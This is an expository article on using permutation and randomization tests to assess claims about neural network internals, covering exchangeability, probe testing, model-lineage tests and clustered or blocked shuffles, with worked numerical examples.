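# Permutation and randomization tests for claims about neural network internals

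## How a randomization test works, and what it tests in a neural network

A randomization test checks whether a pattern in data is stronger than one would expect if the supposed relation behind it did not exist. A researcher computes a number that measures the pattern, then repeatedly scrambles the part of the data that carries the supposed relation and recomputes the number. If the scrambled data often give a number as large as the real data do, the pattern is weak evidence of the relation at best. Statisticians developed these tests in the 1930s for randomized experiments, many of them on crops, and geneticists later used them heavily. The tests are now also relevant to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

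Interpretability tools can return a plausible finding from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was common at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the random network's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold, and a simple classifier could recover the sentiment with some accuracy. Nobody would publish that as a discovery about BERT, because the weights are known to be random. The worry is that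 similar results from trained networks could also be spurious, without anyone knowing in advance.

### The objects of the claims

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them in stages, called *layers*. A *neuron* is the unit that produces one of these numbers. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.4 on one prompt and 0 on another. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation for each word or word fragment, so researchers often take the average over the prompt. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer reads from a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream* and adds its results to it.

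Networks pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so a single neuron may be active for several unrelated things. The simplest claim about a network's internals, that one neuron stands for one concept, therefore often fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews the methods researchers have developed in response. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second model that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *feature*. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a feature has a fixed direction and, on each input, an activation, which is the direction's weight in the sum. A *circuit* is a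 subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task.

Researchers also intervene on a network's internals. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. *Patching* replaces an activation with one from a different input, and *steering* adds a direction to the activations to push the output one way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all three as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour. Decoding a property from the activations cannot show any of these. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network may not use information that can be decoded from it.

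Each of these methods produces a number, such as a correlation, a probe's accuracy, or the drop in performance after an ablation. That number means little unless we know what it would have been if the claimed relation did not exist.

### Eight cups and eight prompts

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the classic randomization test in 1935. In his example, reprinted in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and presents them in an order chosen at random with dice, cards or a table of random numbers. The lady knows there are four of each kind and has to sort the cups into two sets of four.

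Fisher's *null hypothesis* is that the order of milk and tea has no influence on her judgments. He insists that a null hypothesis be exact, because the probabilities are calculated from it. "She can tell the difference" is not exact, because it doesn't specify how often she would be right. The *test statistic*, the number that measures her success, is how many of the four milk-first cups she picks out. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight. Whichever four she picks, the experimenter's random draw had a 1 in 70 chance of choosing the same four. The probabilities of the other outcomes follow by counting. For example, she can get three right and one wrong in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, since there are 4 ways to pick three of the four correct cups and 4 ways to pick one of the four incorrect ones.

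| Milk-first cups picked correctly | Arrangements, out of 70 | Share with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 3 | 16 | 17/70 = 0.243 |
| 2 | 36 | 53/70 = 0.757 |
| 1 | 16 | 69/70 = 0.986 |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 = 1 |

The last column gives the *p-value*, which is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and everything else behind the calculation hold. The p-value includes larger values because a rare result is not necessarily evidence of skill. Fisher imagines that the chance of guessing three right were 1 in 70 and the chance of guessing four right were 16 in 70. Three right would then be no evidence of skill, since guessing would often do better.

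The same test can be applied to a neuron. In this invented example, a researcher suspects that a neuron is active on text about chess and runs the network on eight prompts, four about chess and four about other things. The activations are 2.9, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8 on the chess prompts and 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the others. The null hypothesis is that the activations are unrelated to the chess label, meaning that all 70 ways of attaching four chess labels to these eight numbers were equally likely. The test statistic is the difference between the two averages, 2.3 − 0.7 = 1.6.

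The test only rearranges the labels on the eight activations, so the network does not need to run again. Swapping the labels of the 1.8 and the 1.1 lowers the difference to 1.25, and every other relabelling gives less than that. Only the true labelling reaches 1.6, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. This p-value is one-sided because the claim was that chess *raises* the activation. If the researcher would also have counted a lowered activation as a finding, the labelling that swaps every label would count too, since its difference is −1.6, and the p-value would be 2/70.

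The choice of test statistic can make a large difference to the p-value. Suppose that one chess prompt had scored 1.1 and one of the other prompts 1.8. If the statistic is the difference in averages, two labellings, including the observed one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so p is 2/70, or 0.029. Fisher's statistic instead counts how many of the four highest activations belong to chess prompts. Here that count is three, and p is 17/70, or 0.243. Both tests are valid under the null hypothesis. Only the first takes account of how low the stray chess prompt scored. Computing both and reporting the smaller p-value would not be valid.

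The same procedure works for objects other than neurons, and for an SAE feature the arithmetic is identical. For a probe, the researcher would shuffle the labels, train a new probe on the shuffled labels, and record its accuracy. Shuffling labels may not test a claim about a circuit or about what the network learned in training. The researcher may instead need to randomize the choice of components for the first kind of claim and the weights for the second.

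### Too many arrangements to list

With twenty prompts, ten of each kind, there are 184,756 labellings. With forty there are about 138 billion. The researcher then draws a number of random labellings, call it B, and counts how many give a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random labellings that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

The p-value formula adds one to both the number of random labellings that match or beat the real result and the total number of random labellings, B. Without these ones, the p-value would be zero whenever the real result beat every random one, and *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why that is wrong. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is in effect one more random draw, so, ignoring ties, the real value has a 1/(B + 1) chance of being the largest of the B +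 1 values. The corrected formula gives exactly this probability as the p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that adding one amounts to including the original arrangement among the random ones.

The error is usually small for a single test. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, a researcher who draws 20 labellings, doesn't add one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, and rejects at 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 labellings, the rate is 5.1%. The error becomes serious with many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect. Testing 30,000 SAE features this way will also give about 30 zeros. Correcting for the number of tests cannot remove them, because zero times 30,000 is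 still zero.

The formula also means that no p-value can be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so the minimum is 0.01 with 99 random labellings and 0.001 with 999. When a paper reports p = 0.001 from 999 permutations, that is the smallest possible value, and the result might be only slightly more extreme than that or much more. The test remains valid with a small B, as Phipson and Smyth point out, but it has less power, meaning it is less likely to detect a relation that exists.

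The number of prompts limits how small the p-value can be, and drawing more random labellings does not change that limit. With eight prompts, four in each group, about one random labelling in 70 will match the true one, so even with 10,000 draws the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, simulated an experiment of this size with a large true effect. The test found the effect 90% of the time at a threshold of 0.02, but never at 0.01, because its p-value could not go that low. For a claim about a network, it is usually easy to add more prompts, but they have to be new prompts rather than rewordings of the original eight.

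### An actual draw or an assumption

The arithmetic is the same for the cups and the prompts, but the justification is different. In Fisher's experiment, the 70 arrangements were equally likely because the experimenter chose one at random, with cards or dice. The cups may differ in thickness, temperature or strength, and the lady may favor certain patterns, but the test is still valid because the random choice didn't depend on any of these things. *Randomization inference* is inference that rests on a random assignment the experimenter actually made.

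In the neuron example, topics were not randomly assigned to prompts. The example is closer to another of Fisher's illustrations, discussed by Hemerik and Goeman, which compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. One can shuffle the nationalities and recompute the difference in average height, but nationality was not randomly assigned either. The shuffle is therefore valid only if the observations are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, which means that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. A test that relies on this assumption and rearranges the data to build its null distribution (the values of the test statistic to expect under the null hypothesis) is called a *permutation test*.

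Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, traces "randomization test" to 1937 and "permutation test" to the early 1950s, when some statisticians wanted a name for tests that did not need a randomized experiment. Hemerik finds that authors have used the two terms inconsistently ever since. Many use "randomization test" for both, which is harmless as long as it is clear what justifies the test.

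The p-value can depend heavily on which variable is permuted. *What is a randomization test?* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) reanalyses a trial in which six wards of an Australian hospital stopped weekend services such as physiotherapy, one ward per month in random order, to see whether patients then stayed longer. The test statistic was the simple difference in average log length of stay. Permuting the order of the wards, which the trial had randomized, gave p = 0.083. Permuting the month of admission or the ward, neither of which the trial had randomized, gave p-values below 0.0001 with the same data and statistic. But the wards had different specialities and some illnesses are seasonal, so those shuffles compared the real data with datasets that could not have occurred. A better statistic, adjusted for differences between wards, lowered the legitimate test's p-value to 0.004.

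If all four chess prompts happen to be questions and the other four prompts are statements, a neuron that responds to question marks will get a perfect score and a p-value of 1/70, even if it does not respond to chess. Fisher saw the same problem in his own experiment. If all the milk-first cups had contained sugar and the others had not, the lady could have separated them perfectly without the skill she claimed.

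A researcher can often turn the neuron experiment into a randomized one. The researcher writes eight sentences with a gap in each, picks four at random, and puts "chess" in those gaps and "tennis" in the rest. The null hypothesis is now that in each sentence the activation would be the same with either word. The probability of 1/70 then holds however much the sentences differ, although it applies only to these eight sentences and this pair of words. Unlike in the tea-tasting experiment, the researcher can also run every sentence with both words and measure each difference directly. No inference is then needed for those eight sentences, but it remains uncertain whether other sentences would behave the same way.

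### The bootstrap and the random baseline

Two other procedures also use random draws and are easily mistaken for permutation tests. The *bootstrap* draws new samples, with replacement, from the data within each group. In the chess example, one resample might contain the 2.9 twice and omit the 2.1. Each value keeps its label, so the null hypothesis plays no part in the resampling. The spread of the results estimates how much the difference of 1.6 would vary from one set of prompts to another, and is usually reported as a confidence interval. A bootstrap interval for a probe's accuracy shows how precisely the accuracy was measured, but not whether a probe trained on meaningless labels would have done just as well.

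The bootstrap can also be badly overconfident with so few data. The lowest chess activation is 1.8 and the highest of the others is 1.1, so no resample can give a difference below 0.7. The interval therefore excludes zero with apparent certainty, but in the permutation test, the chance under the null hypothesis that every chess activation exceeds all the others is one in 70.

A *random baseline* is a score from some randomized object, reported alongside a paper's main result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, searches a language model for small circuits by ablating neurons. Over 16 prompts, ablating a circuit of 20 neurons cut the probability of the expected next word to a median of 0.12 times its original value. For comparison, the paper reports that ablating 11 random neurons on one of the prompts left the probability at 0.998 times its original value. This shows that removing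 a few neurons does not always disrupt the model, but a single random set does not show how much random sets vary. In the formula above, one random draw that has a smaller effect than the real circuit gives a p-value of (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Even 99 random sets would not automatically make the comparison a valid test, because the circuit, unlike the random sets, was found by searching for influential neurons.

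### What a p-value is not

Misreadings of p-values are common, even among experts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found the same mistakes in every group.

The chess neuron's p-value of 1/70 is the probability that a neuron unrelated to chess would have its four highest activations on the four chess prompts. The most common mistake is to read a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which here would mean a 1.4% chance that the neuron is unrelated to chess. Among 7,000 neurons unrelated to chess, about 100 will have their four highest activations on the chess prompts. Each of those 100 will have a p-value of 1/70, even though the null hypothesis is true for all of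 them. The probability that a neuron with this p-value responds to chess depends on how many of the tested neurons respond to chess, which the test doesn't measure.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If all eight activations are divided by a thousand, the difference shrinks from 1.6 to 0.0016, but the p-value stays at 1/70. With thousands of prompts, a difference far too small to affect the network's output can have a tiny p-value. A large p-value doesn't prove that a relation is absent. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved", and with three cups of each kind, even a perfect taster could not get a p-value below 1/20.

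*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value means only that the data would be unusual if all of those assumptions held. This can happen by chance, as it did for the 100 neurons above, or because an assumption is false, and the p-value does not identify which one. The chess neuron's activation may really depend on the topic. But the chess prompts could also have been longer, three of them could have been near-copies of each other, or the researcher could have looked through 7,000 neurons and written up the best one.

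## Exchangeability: when shuffling gives a valid comparison

A permutation test is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reordering has the same joint probability distribution as the original. This condition often fails for neural networks, because thousands of activations may come from a few dozen texts, and twenty models may belong to only five families.

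### What exchangeability requires

Independent draws from a single distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) are always exchangeable. But some exchangeable quantities are not independent, as *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) points out. In Fisher's tea experiment, for example, the labels of seven cups determine the eighth, yet all 70 orders of the eight labels are equally likely.

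Exchangeable quantities must all have the same distribution, but that is not enough. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result twice, then tosses it again and writes the new result once. Each of the three entries is heads with probability 1/2. The list reads heads, heads, tails with probability 1/4 but can never read heads, tails, heads, so the entries are not exchangeable. Activations on neighbouring words of a text have a milder version of this problem, since they tend to be more alike than activations on words far apart.

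### Why the observed rank is uniform

Suppose a researcher computes a test statistic on the real data and on B random shuffles. If the data are exchangeable, we can show in four steps that the test is valid. The first step is to treat the values in the data as fixed, but not their order.

1. Exchangeability makes all orders of those values equally likely, so the real order is a uniform random draw from them.
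2. A random shuffle is also a uniform draw from the same orders, whatever order it started from.
3. The real data and the shuffles are therefore B + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and so are the test statistics computed from them.
4. If there are no ties, the real statistic is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest.

The p-value is the real statistic's rank from the top, divided by B + 1. With 99 shuffles, it is at most 0.05 when the real statistic is among the top five of 100, which happens 5% of the time. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) gives a version of this argument that covers ties. Counting ties against the researcher, as the previous section's formula does, can only make the p-value larger. Breaking ties at random makes the rank exactly uniform.

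The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution, but it requires the researcher to fix the test statistic before looking at the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition of a permutation test, which it treats as a test of exchangeability itself.

Sometimes a departure from exchangeability is itself the finding. For example, if a model gives a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders, this suggests that the benchmark file was in its training data.

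The proof also requires the shuffles to be drawn uniformly from all orders, or from a set of rearrangements that forms a mathematical group. Such a set contains the rearrangement that changes nothing, a rearrangement that undoes each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Hemerik and Goeman warn against "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of the observations in each sample to the other sample, because these do not form a group. Several published studies have used them.

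The eight prompts in the chess example show how this goes wrong. There are 6 × 6 = 36 balanced rearrangements, which move the chess label from two of the four chess prompts to two of the others. The true labelling gives a more extreme test statistic than all 36, so a researcher who counts it together with them would report p = 1/37, or 0.027. But three of the 70 possible labellings of these eight activations give a more extreme statistic than all 36 of their own balanced rearrangements, so the chance of such a result under the null hypothesis is 3/70, or 0.043. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that a simple correction works for sets of permutations that are not groups. The researcher draws one extra permutation from the same source and combines its inverse with each of the others before applying them to the data.

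### Three grounds for the assumption

Random assignment is the most secure basis for exchangeability, because the experimenter did the randomizing. Hemerik and Goeman show that the reassignments used in a randomization test don't need to form a mathematical group, as long as they are drawn by the same scheme the experimenter used.

Without random assignment, a researcher can assume that the observations are independent samples from one population under the null hypothesis. Fisher's comparison of English and French heights relies on this assumption. It is rarely literally true of prompts, since researchers write them by hand, generate them from templates or take them from an existing benchmark.

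The remaining justification is a symmetry of the process that produced the data. For instance, suppose each observation is a difference between two paired measurements, and the null hypothesis implies that a difference of +0.4 is as likely as one of −0.4. The researcher can then flip the signs of the differences at random instead of shuffling them. The proof above also holds for any group of transformations that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For a neural network, the researcher can check for such a symmetry in the code that initializes and trains it.

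### A symmetry of training: the order of hidden units

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use a symmetry of this kind in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two language models share an ancestor. This matters to developers who want to enforce a licence and to auditors who want to know where a publicly released model came from.

The null hypothesis is that the weights of the two models, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent. Only the initial weights count as random. Two models with independent initial weights therefore satisfy the null hypothesis even if they trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs, while a model and its fine-tuned copy violate it.

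The symmetry concerns the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a component of every transformer layer. In the Llama family of models, an MLP computes

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where x is the input, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Hidden unit 5 consists of row 5 of G, row 5 of U and column 5 of D. If units 5 and 900 trade places, with all their weights, the MLP's output stays the same for every input. The numbering of the units is arbitrary.

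Here π is a reordering of the units, θ⁰ is the initial weights, and A is the training procedure, so θ₁ = A(θ⁰) is the trained weights. Zhu and colleagues need two conditions. The initialization must be *invariant*, meaning θ⁰ and π(θ⁰) have the same distribution. Standard initializations satisfy this because they draw every unit's weights the same way. Training must be *equivariant*, meaning π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)), so reordering the units after training gives the same network as reordering them before. Common optimizers such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam satisfy this because they update each unit using its gradients, not its index.

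Together the conditions give

π(θ₁) = π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)),

and the last expression has the same distribution as A(θ⁰), which is θ₁. A reordered copy of the trained model is therefore as likely a result of training as the model itself. The researcher can produce thousands of alternative outcomes of training without training anything again.

The algorithm, PERMTEST, works as follows.

1. Compute a similarity score φ(θ₁, θ₂) between the two models.
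2. Draw T random reorderings, apply each to the first model only, and recompute the score against the unchanged second model.
3. Rank the real score among all T + 1 scores, breaking ties at random, and divide the rank by T + 1.

By the theorem, if both conditions hold and θ₂ is independent of θ₁, the p-value is uniform on 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1), …, 1. This is because the original first model and its reordered copies are exchangeable, and they remain so when each is paired with the same independent θ₂. The rank of the real score is therefore uniform.

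Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. According to public documentation, 69 of these pairs have a common ancestor. One similarity score was the negative distance between the two models' weights. With this score and T = 99 reordered copies, all 69 related pairs got the smallest possible p-value, 0.01, while the p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some comparisons with Llama 2 show why the reordered copies are necessary.

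| Compared with Llama 2 | Common ancestor? | Difference between outputs (log scale) | p-value from weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | no | −11.10 | 0.98 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 | 0.75 |
| OpenLLaMA | no | −8.38 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | −10.87 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama | yes | −10.62 | 0.01 |
| Llemma | yes | −10.24 | 0.01 |

CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but its outputs differ more from Llama 2's than do those of Amber, an unrelated model, so similarity of outputs does not identify related models. Earlier researchers had also dismissed the raw distance between weights, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. However, the same distance separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly when each pair's distance is compared with the distances obtained using reordered copies of one of the models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this comparison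 in effect puts the distances on a common scale.

A minimum p-value of 0.01 is coarse, so they also devised a faster test. It matches the hidden units of one model one-to-one with the most similar units of the other, then measures how closely the matching follows the original numbering. Every matching is equally likely if the models are independent, but if one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most units match the unit with the same number. Combining the results over 32 layers gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair, including the one with Llemma, whose additional training amounted to 37.5% of the original training budget.

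The check for false alarms used two models with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights and data order. At four points in training, the weight-distance test gave p-values of 0.07, 0.06, 0.93 and 0.64, and the matching tests gave no p-value below 0.11, so similar training alone did not make the models look related.

### When the symmetry breaks

The theorem fails if training treats units differently according to their index. Suppose a developer gives the first hundred units a higher learning rate. Those units may end up with larger weights in every model trained this way, which would make even independent models resemble each other unit by unit. Reordering the first model's units destroys this resemblance, so the test may falsely indicate that the models share an ancestor.

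Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, can cause the same problem. If the training procedure fixes in advance which units to switch off at each step, it depends on how the units are numbered. If it instead draws them at random each time and treats every unit alike, reordering the units does not change the distribution of outcomes, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the test remains valid. They add that language model developers no longer typically use dropout.

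The theorem's only requirement for the second model is that it be independent of the first. Suppose someone copies a model, fine-tunes it and then scrambles its hidden units to hide the copying. The copy works as before, but its unit 17 might now correspond to unit 4,026 of the original. The real score then looks like one from a random reordering, so the test will probably miss the relationship. Scrambling reduces the test's power but can't raise its false positive rate, because an independent model is still independent after someone reorders its units. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this situation, which matches the units twice, using different weight matrices, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test resists scrambling, but no theorem establishes its validity, although its output was close to uniform on the 141 unrelated pairs.

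### Shuffling individual weights

Shuffling the individual weights within a layer isn't a symmetry of training, unlike reordering its units, which moves each unit together with all its connections. The shuffle mixes weights from different units and leaves a network that computes something else, usually nothing useful.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used this shuffle to study whether trained networks divide into clusters of neurons. Its statistic, the n-cut, is low when connections are strong within clusters and weak between them. The paper compared each trained network with 320 others made by shuffling the weight matrix of every layer. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. So did two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a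 set of small colour photographs.

A network whose n-cut is lower than those of all 320 of its shuffled versions gets p = 1/321, or about 0.003. The null hypothesis is that, given the values of the weights in each layer, every arrangement of them was equally likely. This holds for a freshly initialized network with independent weights, but hardly anyone would expect it to hold for a trained one. Training may, for example, leave some neurons with mostly strong connections and others with mostly weak ones. Shuffling evens this out, which could change the n-cut even if training has no tendency to form clusters. The result does rule out the explanation that the mix of large and small weights is enough to produce such a low n-cut. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

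Reordering whole units would not have helped here, because it leaves the n-cut unchanged. The n-cut depends on which neurons connect to which, not on how they are numbered. A permutation test needs a rearrangement that preserves the distribution of the data under the null hypothesis but changes the test statistic.

### Tokens from the same text

Researchers often treat the activations on each *token*, meaning a word or word fragment, as a separate observation. In one experiment, a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, generated over 10,000 tokens while answering 50 exam questions. A simple classifier then predicted which response each token came from, using the token's activations at layer 10. It was right for over 90% of the tokens it had not trained on, compared with 2% by chance. A different kind of classifier reached 65%. Tokens from different responses are therefore not exchangeable.

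Suppose a researcher claims that a model's activations encode whether its final answer will be correct. All tokens of a response share one label, "correct" or "incorrect". A probe trained on some tokens from every response can learn to identify each response and memorize its label. It will then score well on the remaining tokens even if the activations carry no general information about correctness.

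Shuffling the labels over all 10,000 tokens doesn't reveal the problem. It labels half the tokens of a response "correct" and half "incorrect", which could never happen in the real data, and a probe then gains nothing by recognizing the response. The real accuracy will therefore beat the shuffled ones for a reason unrelated to the claim. The researcher should instead shuffle the 50 labels among the 50 responses, and test the probe on responses with no tokens in its training data.

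The same error affects simpler statistics. Suppose each of 50 responses has 200 tokens, a neuron's activations on any two tokens of the same response have a correlation of 0.1, and the neuron is unrelated to correctness. The variance of the difference between its average activations on correct and incorrect responses is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. Shuffling individual tokens produces differences that lack nearly all of this extra variation, so a test at the 5% threshold would report an effect about 67% of the time.

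Prompts have the same problem when many of them come from one template. Suppose a researcher writes two sentences about chess and two about other subjects, then rewords each one ten times to make forty prompts. There are 138 billion ways to label twenty of the forty prompts as chess, but only 6 ways to label two of the four original sentences. If rewordings of the same sentence behave alike, the smallest p-value the experiment can justify is 1/6.

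### Models from the same family

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined four metrics of how much a language model uses the same internal representations for different languages. They computed each metric for 21 models. They also fine-tuned each model on English tasks and measured its accuracy on the same tasks in other languages, which they call transfer. A useful metric should be higher in models that transfer better.

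The 21 models came from five families, with five each from BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 and one from SmolLM3. Models in a family share an architecture, training data and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Holmström and colleagues therefore ran two permutation tests with 10,000 shuffles each. One shuffled the transfer scores among all the models, and the other shuffled them only within families.

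| Metric | Rank correlation with transfer | p-value, free shuffle | p-value, shuffle within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO: how often a token's nearest neighbours are in other languages | 0.90 | .0001 | .014 |
| ANC: how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation | 0.84 | .0001 | .405 |
| λ: how often a token fits another language's activations better than its own | 0.52 | .018 | .056 |
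| CKA: how similar the overall geometry is between languages | 0.14 | .558 | .931 |

The p-value for ANC rose from .0001 to .405. ANC's strong correlation with transfer comes mainly from differences between families. For example, the OPT models were trained almost entirely on English and have low ANC and poor transfer, while the Qwen3 models are high on both. Any other property that separates these families in the same order would also correlate with transfer. Within the XGLM family, models with higher ANC tended to transfer worse, with a correlation of −0.70, although five models are too few to conclude much.

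ILO does better, with a p-value of .014, but even models within a family may not be exchangeable. They differ in size, and larger models tend both to share more between languages and to transfer better. Holmström and colleagues controlled for size, and the correlation for ILO stayed at 0.84, but they calculated it across all 21 models, so neither check controls for both family and size.

### Shuffling within blocks and shuffling whole clusters

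A restricted permutation test uses only rearrangements that are equally likely under the null hypothesis. In their test within families, Holmström and colleagues shuffle within *blocks*. This holds the differences between families fixed and tests whether the relation exists among models of the same family. Moving the labels of whole *clusters*, such as the 50 responses, treats each cluster as a single observation and tests whether the relation exists between clusters.

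The choice depends on where the label varies. If it is constant within a text, the researcher has to shuffle between texts, because shuffling within a text changes nothing. If it varies within matched groups, shuffling within those groups is usually better. Suppose a researcher writes five pairs of prompts, matched within each pair for length and style, with one prompt per pair about chess, and records the following activations for a neuron.

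| Pair | Chess prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The difference between the averages is 0.3. Of the 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, 101 give a difference at least this large, so a free shuffle gives p = 0.40. Swapping labels only within pairs allows 2⁵ = 32 labellings, and the real one gives the largest difference, so p is 1/32, or 0.031. The free shuffle gives a larger p because it includes the large differences between pairs. Ignoring the pairing here would lead the researcher to miss a real effect, whereas ignoring the structure of the 50 responses would produce false ones.

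Restricting the shuffle leaves fewer rearrangements, which limits how small the p-value can be. Four pairs have only 16 labellings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16 and no result can reach the 5% threshold. A free shuffle of the same eight prompts could give a p-value of 1/70. Moving whole clusters can weaken a test even more. If Holmström and colleagues had tested the differences between families, they would have had five family averages and 120 ways to arrange them. They put the effective sample size for such comparisons at close to five. Increasing it would require more families rather than more sizes of BLOOM.

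Reducing each cluster to one number is often the simplest solution. Suppose a researcher correlates two quantities within each of 20 responses and finds a positive correlation in 18. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 18 or more positives would be 211/2²⁰, or 0.0002, however many tokens the responses contain. The chance of 11 or more positives would be 0.41. Pooling 10,000 points from each response could make a split of 11 to 9 look like overwhelming evidence, because the test would compare 110,000 points with 90,000.

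Blocks can also fail to account for some of the dependence. Holmström and colleagues repeated their analysis for individual languages, shuffling the transfer scores of nine languages within each model. ANC between English and the target language correlated positively with transfer in 20 of the 21 models (p < .001). This doesn't contradict the result within families, because it concerns which languages a given model handles well, not which models transfer well. But the same nine languages appear in every model, so if Spanish is close to English and easy for all of them, the 21 correlations mostly reflect the same fact about Spanish. Reordering the languages in the same way in every model would preserve this dependence and still leave 9! = 362,880 arrangements.

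Blocks are impractical when the nuisance is continuous, such as prompt length, or when there are many nuisances. One can then assume that an activation is a weighted sum of the nuisances plus noise, and that only the noise is exchangeable. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, prove that one test built on this assumption has a false positive rate of at most twice the nominal threshold, and that no smaller bound is possible in general. In their simulations with 300 observations and 100 nuisance variables, a nominal 5% test gave false positives less than 1% of the time.

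Li and colleagues also extend the method to noise that is only approximately exchangeable, with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the noise departs from exchangeability. A similar bound holds for any permutation test. If no event's probability differs by more than δ between the data's real distribution and some exchangeable one, a test at threshold α has a false positive rate of at most α + δ. δ may be small for prompts that a researcher wrote separately, but for 10,000 tokens from 50 responses it is so close to 1 that the bound is useless.

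## Shuffled labels and control tasks for probes

Researchers usually test whether a probe's accuracy is better than chance by shuffling the labels and retraining the probe. The null hypothesis is that the data and the labels are independent, as *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states for classifiers in general. For a probe, this means an input's activations carry no information about its label.

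### The procedure

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set, with related prompts on the same side.
2. Train the probe on the training set and record its accuracy on the held-out set.
3. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, or among whole clusters if the prompts in a cluster share a label.
4. Train a new probe on the shuffled training labels, with the same settings, and score it against the shuffled held-out labels.
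5. Repeat the shuffling and retraining B times, and compute the p-value from the real accuracy's rank.

The held-out set is necessary because probes overfit. With 4,096 activations per prompt and 500 training prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly. Its training accuracy would then be 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test could not detect a difference between them.

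Shuffling only the labels used to score the original probe avoids the slow step of retraining, but *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that it changes the null hypothesis. The test is then whether that particular probe does better than chance, rather than whether the training procedure can learn any probe that does. The shortcut is much worse if the researcher also scores the probe on its own training data. A probe that has memorized meaningless labels gets 100% on them and about 50% on any reshuffling, so the test rejects the null hypothesis every time.

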